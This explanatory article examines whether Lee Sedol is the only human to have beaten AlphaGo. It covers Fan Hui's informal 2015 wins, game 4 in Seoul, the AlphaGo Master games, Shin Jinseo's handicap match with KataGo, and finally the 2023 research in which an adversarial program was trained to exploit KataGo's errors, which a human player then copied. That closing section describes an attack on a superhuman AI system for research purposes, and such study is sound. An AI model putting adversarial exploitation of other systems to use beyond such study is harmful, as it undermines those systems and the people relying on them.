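# Is Lee Sedol the only human ever to beat AlphaGo?

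## The claim, the versions of AlphaGo, and the two games Fan Hui won

AlphaGo is a computer program developed by the London company DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016, it played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. AlphaGo won four games and Lee won one, the fourth. Journalists often describe him as the only person who ever beat the program. When he retired in November 2019, AFP wrote that he "remains the only person to have won a game against AlphaGo".

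The claim that Lee Sedol is the only human ever to beat AlphaGo is true only of official games, meaning games played under agreed conditions whose results count towards an announced match or event. Fan Hui, a professional based in Bordeaux, beat AlphaGo twice in informal games in October 2015, and DeepMind published the results. People have since beaten a Go program stronger than any human, so Lee's record does not show that humans cannot beat such programs.

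### The rules and terms of Go

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black moves first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points normally can't be captured, since the opponent would have to fill both at once. At the end, each side counts the territory it has surrounded and, under the Chinese rules used in the AlphaGo matches, its stones on the board. White also receives extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. In these matches komi was 7.5 points, with the half point included to rule out a draw.

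When two players differ in strength, the weaker one may put handicap stones on the board before play begins. An even game is played without them. Strong amateurs hold amateur dan grades, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. Each player has a clock. When a player's main time runs out, they enter overtime, called byo-yomi, and must make each move within a short fixed period, such as 30 seconds. A player with three periods can overrun twice but loses on the third overrun.

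### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can try every line. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the *Nature* paper in which DeepMind presented the program, describe how AlphaGo cut the problem down. A policy network gives each possible move a probability of being worth playing. It learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and on positions it had not seen before it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. The tree search then uses both networks to look ahead. From any position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

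Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result so far of the lines that begin with the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search scores each new position by averaging equally the value network's estimate and the result of a quick, crude playout to the end of the game. It then adds that score to the average Q of every move that led to the position. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. Programmers measure the search effort in visits, the number of positions a program examines before it makes a move.

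Under the formula, the search explores a move with a low P less at first, although good results can still lift it to the top. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) recalls the best-known case, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at Seoul. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The program resigned once it estimated its chances of winning at below 10%.

### The versions, and KataGo

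"AlphaGo" refers to a series of programs that differ greatly in strength. The table gives DeepMind's own ratings on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Date | Hardware | Elo rating | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Fan Hui |
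| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Leading professionals online; Ke Jie and others in Wuzhen |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | None in public |

The hardware figures come from DeepMind (2017). Okun, who covered the May 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, reported that Master ran on a single TPU. Scientific American reported that Master first appeared as an anonymous player on Go websites, before DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, identified it on 4 January 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the Lee version 100–0.

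By these ratings AlphaGo Lee would win about 97 games in 100 against AlphaGo Fan. According to Okun, David Silver, who led the research, told the Wuzhen audience that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. He warned that such figures, which come from games between programs, may not carry over to games against people.

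KataGo is a separate, freely available Go program that was published in 2019 and trained by playing against itself. AlphaGo stopped playing in 2017, so the later human wins were against KataGo.

The claim about Lee depends heavily on its wording. AFP's wording, taken literally, means that nobody else won any game against any version of AlphaGo. A more careful speaker would mean that nobody else won an official, public, even game against it. Many readers probably take it as the broader claim that nobody else has ever beaten a superhuman Go program, meaning one stronger than the best human players in ordinary play.

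The broad statement is false. One person has beaten KataGo with a strategy learned from an attacking program. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in July 2026 with two handicap stones, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap. The evidence on the literal statement is ten games played in one week in London.

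### Ten games in October 2015

To test AlphaGo, DeepMind invited Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match and wrote about it in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). DeepMind told him what the job was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. To keep him independent, the company sponsored a London tournament instead of paying him. Fan Hui played on an ordinary board. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and 5-dan player, placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan Hui's moves into the computer, and another DeepMind representative pressed the clock.

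Fan Hui and AlphaGo played two games a day, a formal one in the morning and an informal one in the afternoon. In the formal games, each player had one hour, followed by three byo-yomi periods of 30 seconds. The informal games had only the byo-yomi periods. The conditions were otherwise the same, with Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5 points and no handicap stones. Before the match, Fan Hui chose the time limits and playing conditions, and the two sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the outcome. Silver and colleagues list all ten results.

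| Date | Formal game | Informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Fan Hui Black; AlphaGo won by 2.5 points | Fan Hui Black; **Fan Hui won**, AlphaGo resigned |
| 6 October | AlphaGo Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned | AlphaGo Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned |
| 7 October | Fan Hui Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned | Fan Hui Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned |
| 8 October | AlphaGo Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned | AlphaGo Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned |
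| 9 October | Fan Hui Black; AlphaGo won, Fan Hui resigned | AlphaGo Black; **Fan Hui won**, AlphaGo resigned |

Nobody disputes who won the first game, but Manning gives the margin as 1.5 points, not 2.5. He admits that he did not record every detail at the time.

Fan Hui lost the formal games 0–5 and the informal games 2–3, winning once as Black and once as White. AlphaGo resigned both of the games he won, so he didn't win either on time or by just a point or two. It was programmed to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

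The formal games were less one-sided than 5–0 sounds. In the British Go Journal, Manning describes a third game in which AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return and then played a move he calls "particularly crass". Fan Hui was in a position to win, but he overreached with his 65th move, failed to make one of his groups safe, and was so upset that he had to go out for a walk. In the second game he had missed a chance to punish a mistake in the opening. A European champion could put the program in trouble, which is roughly consistent with Fan Hui's two wins in ten games.

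It is harder to say why both wins came in the afternoon. After the second day, Fan Hui thought longer time limits would help him, yet he did better with the shorter ones. A poster in the January 2016 Go forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* guessed that the program struggled when time was tight. That may be so, but ten games are too few to show it. If two wins fall at random among ten games, both land in the informal five about two times in nine.

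### How the two wins dropped out of the story

DeepMind reported the informal games but gave them little prominence. The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the score as 5 games to 0. The informal 3–2 result appears in the methods section and in a table of supporting data near the end. Silver and colleagues print all the moves of the five formal games but show only one position from the informal games, to illustrate how AlphaGo picked a move.

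Huang (2016) likewise gave only the 5–0 score in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, a message posted to a mailing list for Go programmers on the day of the announcement. Within days, readers of the paper noticed the informal games, whose score was in the methods section. The forum poster remarked that he had not seen much mention of them. On the mailing list, Darren Cook pointed out that Fan Hui had won two of them even though he played them after the formal game each day, when he should have been tired. Cook also asked whether anyone had uploaded the game records. By then the press had already reported the 5–0 result, and the informal score was unlikely to get as much attention.

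### Whether the two wins count

The best reason for leaving out Fan Hui's two wins is that both sides agreed before the match that the afternoon games would not affect the outcome. Players may experiment when nothing is at stake. Manning notes that openings from the afternoon games turned up again in the fourth and fifth formal games, so Fan Hui may have treated the afternoon games partly as practice. The agreement alone is enough to make the two wins unofficial, so the careful version of the claim about Lee still holds.

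Other objections carry less weight. Both players had the same fast time limits, and 30 seconds a move was no great hardship for AlphaGo, which won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on one machine with five seconds a move. Some accounts also give Lee's win as AlphaGo's only loss in 74 official games. That total includes the 60 games that AlphaGo Master played online around New Year 2017, all but one of them in byo-yomi of 20 or 30 seconds. Anyone who counts those wins can hardly exclude Fan Hui's because his games were fast.

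The informal games also had no audience, but neither did the formal ones, which DeepMind kept secret until 27 January 2016. Everyone still accepts the formal games as the first time a program beat a professional in even games on the full-sized board.

AlphaGo Fan was far weaker than the version that played in Seoul, and few people at the time thought it could match the very best players. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games for the British Go Journal, doubted that it was strong enough to play the world's top professionals. Lee Sedol made a similar distinction before his own match. In a statement reproduced in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, he called that match the first time a computer had challenged "a top human pro in an even game". These are good reasons not to say that Fan Hui beat a superhuman program, but he still beat AlphaGo, since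 DeepMind and the press used that name for the program that beat him 5–0 in the same week.

Several facts favor counting Fan Hui's two wins: he was a professional, the games were even, the conditions were fixed in advance, and DeepMind published its losses in a leading scientific journal. DeepMind also used the informal games as evidence. To rate AlphaGo against human players, it added the results of all ten games to its internal tournament, ignoring the difference in time limits. Its paper rates Fan Hui at 2,908 and the version he faced at 3,140. A gap of 232 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games, very close to AlphaGo's eight wins in ten. The gap would presumably have been larger if DeepMind had used only the five formal games. DeepMind therefore treated Fan Hui's two wins as real evidence of its program's strength, and it is hard to see why anyone else should discount them,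 so AFP's sentence is false as written.

It is less certain that Fan Hui was the only other person to win a game, because people also played AlphaGo in private. Manning played it during the preliminary discussions and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly of dan strength but was not convinced that it had reached professional level. Fan Hui went on to work with DeepMind, and the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) names him among the professionals who analysed the Seoul games for the company. No full record of AlphaGo's private games has been found, so the true number of human wins before Seoul may be higher than the two that are documented.

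## How Lee Sedol won the fourth game in Seoul

Lee's win was official, unlike Fan Hui's two informal wins. DeepMind announced the match in advance and streamed every game live. Hassabis (2016) set out the conditions in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* the day before play began. The games were even, with the same rules and komi as in October 2015. Each side had two hours and then three byo-yomi periods of 60 seconds, twice what Fan Hui had in his formal games. The winner of the match would receive $1 million. Lee received $150,000 for taking part, plus $20,000 for the game he won.

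| Date (2016) | Black | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won, Lee resigned | 186 |
| 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo won, Lee resigned | 211 |
| 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won, Lee resigned | 176 |
| 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | **Lee won**, AlphaGo resigned | 180 |
| 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won, Lee resigned | 280 |

AlphaGo had already won the match when Lee beat it on 13 March. The two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score, so the fourth game still counted towards the final 4–1 result.

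Lee had spent the first three games looking for a weakness in AlphaGo. He attacked in the first and played safe in the second. In the third he was losing when he started a complicated ko fight, in which the two sides can capture single stones back and forth. David Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Lee had built a double ko, which no earlier Go program had handled correctly, but AlphaGo handled it without trouble.

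### Move 78

In the fourth game Lee took secure territory at the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework in the middle, and invaded it late. Go players call this strategy amashi. Michael Redmond, the American 9-dan professional who commented on the match in English, thought Lee had been trying it without success since the second game (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). For a long time the strategy seemed to be failing again. AlphaGo gave up four stones to gain the initiative, and by move 76 commentators had begun to expect Lee to lose.

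On move 78, Lee placed a stone at L11, near the centre, between black stones at K11 and M11. (Letters mark the columns from the left and numbers the rows from the bottom.) Go players call such a move a wedge. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called Lee's move a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming.

AlphaGo's reply at K10 was a mistake. Its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Hassabis gave these figures in tweets, which WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported the same day.

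AlphaGo then made a string of very bad moves between moves 87 and 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. The program chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not to keep the margin small. When every sensible move appears to lose, a program of this kind may try moves that work only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought these moves were typical of programs that use the same kind of search.

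Lee had used up his two hours and two of his three byo-yomi periods, so he would lose if he took more than 60 seconds over any remaining move. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that he played under this limit for nearly two hours. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

Hassabis said in a press statement, reproduced by beSUCCESS, that Lee had been "too good for AlphaGo today" and had pressured the program into mistakes. According to Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016), he told reporters that the loss would help his team find weaknesses to fix.

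### How a search can miss such a move

The formula that guided AlphaGo's tree search shows how the program could neglect a move. Written out in full, the rule was to follow the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

As before, Q is the move's average result so far and P is its probability from the policy network. N is now the number of times the search has visited the current position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move from there. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried. The second term is a bonus for likely moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

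Suppose c = 5, N = 10,000 and P = 0.0001, and the search has never tried the move, so n = 0. The bonus is then 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, which is only five percentage points if Q runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from AlphaGo's records of the game.

Whether a bonus of 0.05 is enough depends on the values of the other moves. Suppose White's ordinary moves in the position average 0.30. If the program starts untried moves at Q = 0, it won't try the unlikely move until the bonus alone reaches about 0.30, which takes some 360,000 visits to that one position. If it instead starts untried moves at the average for the position, a bonus of 0.05 may be enough for it to try the move early. But the first try halves the bonus, and after nine tries only 0.005 is left. Unless the first few results look good, the search turns to other moves.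 A move that works only after several more unlikely moves is especially easy to miss.

DeepMind's summary of the match on the Google blog puts the chance that a human would play Lee's move 78 at one in 10,000 (P = 0.0001). It gives the same figure for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, the move for which the figure is best known. The figure measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is.

Move 37 also shows that low probability cannot fully explain AlphaGo's mistake. AlphaGo found that move even though DeepMind estimated it to be just as unlikely as move 78, and Lee needed more than 12 minutes to answer it, as Dean notes. Once Lee had played move 78, its low probability no longer mattered, because AlphaGo only had to find the right reply. It still chose the wrong one and put its chance of winning at 70%. Either its search missed Lee's strongest follow-up moves, or its value network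 misjudged the positions they led to.

In a later talk on AlphaGo, DeepMind asked whether the answer had lain too deep in the search tree or whether the value network had trained on too few similar positions. It did not choose between the two explanations, but said it had fixed the problem in AlphaGo's latest version.

Silver's account points more towards gaps in what the program had learned. On the day of the game he spoke of "holes in its knowledge", which he said were hard to find by internal testing alone. In the podcast interview, recorded after Lee retired, he called them delusions. The team knew before the match that in about one game in five AlphaGo would misjudge a position for tens of moves. He said it seemed to play far above any human level except when it had a delusion, when the opposite was true. Game 4 fits this description only roughly, since AlphaGo's estimate collapsed about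 eight moves after the mistake, though the bad moves went on for longer.

Silver had predicted from that rate that AlphaGo would win 4–1. If each game independently carried DeepMind's one-in-five risk of a delusion, and AlphaGo lost exactly the games in which one occurred, it would win 4–1 about 41% of the time and 5–0 about 33% of the time, so Lee could easily have finished without a win. Such a weakness also leads to a loss only if the opponent steers the game into it and then plays well enough to profit.

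### Whether move 78 should have worked

Move 78 could have been refuted. Garlock reports that Redmond called it "really brilliant" on the day, but after going through the game carefully was convinced by the next morning that it did not work. Members of the DeepMind team were still going over the key positions with him at breakfast, trying to understand what had happened to their program.

The refutation is a stone at L10, directly below the wedge and one point to the right of where AlphaGo played. A poster in the forum thread *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018) attributes this verdict to Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional.

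Computers took a while to find Lee's move 78. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* describes a test of Leela Zero, a free program that learned by playing against itself, like AlphaGo Zero. A user set up the position before move 78 and let the program search it for about five million playouts. Leela Zero never searched the wedge Lee played, and it apparently did not find the reply at L10 either. The test used a small network, and its result is better evidence of how hard the move was for such programs to find than of whether the move was good.

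AI Sensei's January 2020 review, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)*, found that KataGo did better and would have stayed comfortably ahead as Black after move 78. Together with the professional analysis, this makes it fairly clear that Lee was losing before the move and would still have been losing if AlphaGo had answered it correctly.

That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because every move in a lost position fails against perfect play, and the best practical choice is the move that is hardest to answer. Solomon, a strong amateur writing on a Go forum, first suggested in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that the wedge was a bluff, but then took it back. He argued that a player who sets a trap in the opening knowingly plays an inferior move, whereas Lee's move was at least the best available. It was also the most complicated, and so the most likely to cause a mistake.

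### What Lee has said about the win

Lee Sedol had expected to win all five games or lose just one. After losing the first three and winning the fourth, he told reporters that he had never felt so good about winning a single game (Lee and Park, *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*, 2017). He also said that AlphaGo had trouble responding to certain unexpected moves and then made further mistakes (AFP, *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer*, 2016).

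Lee later became more modest about the win. In his 2019 retirement interview with the Yonhap news agency, he said it was probably due to a bug in the program (CNN, 2019). He said his move could not be "countered straightforwardly" and that AlphaGo had responded in an unusual way. On a television show in June 2020, he said he had won one game because luck was on his side, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

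Lee is even franker in his memoir, *Counting the Stones of Life*. According to the summary in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he meant the move to make the computer miscalculate and would not have played it against a human. He felt that he had cheated, so he played the fifth game without tricks. By this account, the move was closer to the trick play that Solomon had ruled out.

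Lee may well have been both cunning and lucky. He could try to exploit the program's difficulty with surprises without knowing that this particular surprise would work. "Bug" is a less apt word if it suggests a faulty line of code, since DeepMind described a gap in what AlphaGo had learned. The win is official either way, because strong players regularly choose moves to suit an opponent and a loss caused by a miscalculation still counts.

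In recent years Lee has talked more about the match than about his one win. In *8 years later*, a piece for Google's blog, Lee (2024) admits that he underestimated AlphaGo and expected an easy victory. In April 2026, on stage with Hassabis in Seoul, he called the match "an incredible stroke of luck" that changed his life, meaning the chance to play it, as Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) reported. In August 2026 he told a Korean newspaper that it was an honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo. Fan Hui had played it earlier, so Lee seems to have forgotten him or to be thinking only of the world's top players. The newspaper's article, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026), also quotes him as regretting that he knew so little about AI and prepared so poorly. He thought much might have gone differently with better preparation.

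Others have worded the claim more carefully. CNN described the fourth game as the only time AlphaGo had lost "in competition", and Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would remember Lee as the last person to beat AlphaGo. Both descriptions are consistent with Fan Hui's earlier informal wins.

### The fifth game

Lee's win drew far more attention than Fan Hui's had. Fan recalls in *Game 5*, a commentary he later wrote for DeepMind, that CNN and the BBC came to report on the match and that Go Game Guru's daily visitors rose tenfold.

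The rules called for a random choice of colours in the last game, but Lee asked to play Black because he had won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed to the request. Lee again took territory early and left AlphaGo the centre. At move 48 AlphaGo began a sequence in the lower right that lost points without gaining anything in return, and Lee took the lead. Redmond compared the mistake to the one in the fourth game. He suspected that the program had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a well-known capturing technique that human players learn as a pattern but that takes many moves to work out from scratch.

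AlphaGo's estimates showed it winning throughout, but Silver recalls that he and his DeepMind colleagues thought this was another delusion and did not believe the estimates until the last few moves. The program had drawn level by about move 90, and it then edged ahead and defended its small lead through a long endgame. Lee resigned after 280 moves and about five hours of play. He had lost the match 4–1, but he maintained that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

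## Top professionals against AlphaGo and KataGo after Seoul

DeepMind strengthened AlphaGo after Seoul, and between December 2016 and May 2017 the program won 64 games in a row against professionals, including most of the best players in China, South Korea and Japan. These results contradicted Lee's view that humans could still challenge it.

### Sixty games online

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, a Go server. The account changed its name to Master the next day, and after 30 games it moved to another server, FoxGo. It played about ten games on most days and hardly rested between them, so many people soon suspected it was a program. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person who could beat it. By the time Hassabis revealed on 4 January that Master was AlphaGo, it had won 60 games and lost none.

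Its opponents were 44 professionals. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost three times, although he knew in advance that he was playing AlphaGo. Park Junghwan of South Korea lost five times. Shin Jinseo, who played KataGo nine years later, resigned after 139 moves. Lee Sedol did not take part.

The human resigned in forty-five of the games and ran out of time in one. Master won the other fourteen by 0.5 to 7.5 points. It won even the two games in which its operator accidentally entered a move it had not chosen.

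One game may have ended in a tie, which would not count as a human win. 9to5Google reported that Master had more than 50 wins and one tie, which happened because the human player's connection timed out. Netimperative wrote that Master had won every game "except perhaps for one". The usual list of 60 games contains no tie, so whoever compiled it apparently left out the interrupted game.

The games were very fast. Until 1 January the players had only short byo-yomi periods, and from then on they also had one minute of main time. The veteran Nie Weiping had 60 seconds a move because of his age. In a tweet quoted in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), Hassabis described the games as "unofficial online games at fast time controls". So by DeepMind's own description, they were no more official than Fan Hui's afternoon games.

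### Wuzhen

The official games took place in May 2017 at the summit in Wuzhen. Ke Jie had three hours and five byo-yomi periods of 60 seconds, much more time than Lee had in Seoul. The match prize was $1.5 million for the winner and $300,000 for the loser. AlphaGo also played a team of five world champions, who discussed every move.

| Date (2017) | Black | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
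| 23 May | Ke Jie | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won by 0.5 points | 289 |
| 25 May | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | AlphaGo won, Ke Jie resigned | 155 |
| 26 May (pairs) | Gu Li and AlphaGo | Lian Xiao and AlphaGo | Lian Xiao and AlphaGo won, Black resigned | 220 |
| 26 May (team) | Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing, Zhou Ruiyang | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won, the team resigned | 254 |
| 27 May | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | AlphaGo won, Ke Jie resigned | 209 |

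Ke Jie probably did not come close to winning his first game, although he lost by only half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo chose moves without regard to the size of its margin, so when it was ahead it would give up points if that made the win safer.

The second game may have been closer. About an hour into it, Hassabis tweeted that Ke Jie was playing perfectly according to AlphaGo's evaluations. Ke Jie then lost ground in the lower part of the board and resigned after AlphaGo simplified the position. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that people in 2017 still gave Ke Jie a chance, though Morse himself does not think Ke Jie could have won a single game.

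The pair game is an odd case if the claim about Lee is taken literally. Each side consisted of one professional and one copy of AlphaGo, who took turns to move. After move 198 the AlphaGo on Gu Li's side proposed resigning, but Gu Li refused, and his side played another 22 moves before giving up. Lian Xiao, who had lost all three of his online games to Master, was therefore on a side that beat AlphaGo. But it would be an exaggeration to say that he beat AlphaGo, because AlphaGo made half of his side's moves and one copy of it was bound to lose whichever side won.

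After the summit, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition and moved its Go researchers to other work, so no one else could beat it in an official game.

Lee's record therefore stands partly because other people had very few chances to match it. The often-quoted total of 74 official games includes 60 online games that Hassabis called unofficial. The other 14 are Fan Hui's five formal games, Lee's five, Ke Jie's three and the team game. AlphaGo won 13 of these official games and lost one, and only four of them came after Seoul.

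### What 63 losses prove

The online games are still useful evidence of how hard AlphaGo was to beat. Suppose that a professional has the same chance p of winning every game, and that the result of one game does not affect the next. The chance of losing n games in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of p that is compatible with the losses at 95% confidence:

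p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 60 online games and Ke Jie's three at Wuzhen together, n = 63 and p is about 4.6%. For Ke Jie's three games alone, p is about 63%. Three losses are weak evidence, since even a player with a 50% chance in each game would lose three in a row one time in eight. Nearly all the evidence for the 4.6% figure therefore comes from the online games, which were fast and unofficial.

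The true chance was probably well below 4.6%, which is only an upper limit. DeepMind rated Master 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, which implies that a player as strong as AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 600 against Master. But Silver's warning about such ratings applies here too.

AlphaGo had become more reliable, at least in fast games. If Master had lost one game in five, the rate at which DeepMind expected delusions in Seoul, its chance of winning 63 in a row would have been less than one in a million.

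The assumptions behind the calculation are imperfect:

- Master's opponents ranged from a 1-dan professional to the world's top-ranked player, so they did not all have the same chance.
- Several players faced it more than once, and others could study the earlier games, so the results were not independent.
- Short time limits probably hurt the humans more than the program, so their chances might have been better in slow games.

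A more basic problem is that a long run of losses cannot rule out a weakness the players don't know about. The players in these games were mostly trying to win by playing good Go. If a program has a weakness that people can learn to exploit, their chance of winning may be close to zero until somebody finds the weakness and very high afterwards.

### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

After AlphaGo's retirement, professionals kept playing other strong programs in practice and in casual online games. According to Morse, nobody staged a serious match with substantial prize money until July 2026, when Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. A Korean publisher of mathematics textbooks and the Korea Economic Daily organised the match. In *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, 정 (2026) explains that Shin received two handicap stones because the organisers accepted that the program was stronger.

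The time rules also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game plus 30-second byo-yomi, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the stones and the extra time as an attempt to make the chances roughly equal.

| Date (2026) | Result | Moves |
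|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won, Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | **Shin won** by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | **Shin won** by 11.5 points | 221 |

The first game's result comes from *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), the second's from 천, and the third's from 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). 羊城晚报 gives the length of the second game as 299 moves instead of 290.

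In the first game, KataGo made a very unusual opening move. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. Shin became too cautious, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

Shin prepared a different plan for the second game. In one corner he chose the "flying knife", a long, complicated opening sequence that he knew by heart. It settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The program attacked strongly in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing. But he found the right answers and kept enough of his lead to win.

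He avoided fights in the third game and concentrated on territory. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he launched an attack at move 80 that helped him build a large area from the top of the board to the centre. He won comfortably.

### How much the two stones were worth

Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received a komi of half a point instead of the usual 7.5. Morse puts the combined advantage at about 18 to 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报 at about 17. At the start of the third game, Shin was estimated to have an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning.

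A player with a 99% chance of winning can still lose, because the estimate is based on both sides playing about as well as the program from then on, and people don't. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves in this match. KataGo was better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. An imprecise move may lose a professional only a fifth of a point, but many such losses over a whole game can use up a large lead.

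Shin started the second and third games with a lead of 18.5 points and lost about 14 points of it in the second and about 7 in the third. He would have lost both games if he had given up as many points in even games with normal komi, where the two sides start roughly level. This comparison is only a rough guide, because players adapt to the score. Shin knowingly gave up some points to keep the position simple, which he could not have done safely without the handicap.

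The wins were still impressive. Morse says FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, and slightly fewer against the very best. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But Shin is far stronger than the average professional, and he had hours to think, while FineArt's opponents get a minute per move.

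KataGo was probably not using its strongest settings for the match either. It has a mode for handicap games that makes it play more aggressively, as if its opponent were weaker. Morse believes the organisers had turned this mode off, although the strange opening move in the first game made him wonder. He has heard that the sponsors want to hold the match every year and may use stronger settings next time.

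### Whether Shin was the first to beat KataGo

Korean newspapers called Shin's win on 19 July a first. 서울신문's headline, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), calls him the first human to break through KataGo's wall, though the article's summary mentions the two-stone handicap. 천 is more careful, and probably right, in calling him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap.

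PC Gamer wrote in September 2026 that Shin "became the first human to defeat the AI platform KataGo on July 21". He was not the first, and he had already beaten the program on 19 July. PC Gamer's own *A human has beat an AI* had reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. In February 2023, Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* called those wins the first by a human over a Go program since Lee's in 2016. Pelrine played without handicap stones, but he used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat KataGo.

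## How a person beat KataGo with a strategy learned from a program

Pelrine was one of those researchers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the program they trained beat KataGo almost every time. Pelrine then studied its games and beat KataGo himself. Only his wins show that a person can beat KataGo this way, but the program played far more games, which show how little extra search helps KataGo against it.

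### The program that beat KataGo

An adversarial policy is a program that learns to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its errors, without learning to play well in general. KataGo trains against itself, but this adversarial policy trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The adversarial policy learned only from positions where it was about to move, so that it would not pick up KataGo's style.

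The researchers also changed the tree search. A Go program normally looks ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversarial policy instead used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone can do because KataGo is freely available. During the games, the adversarial policy could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

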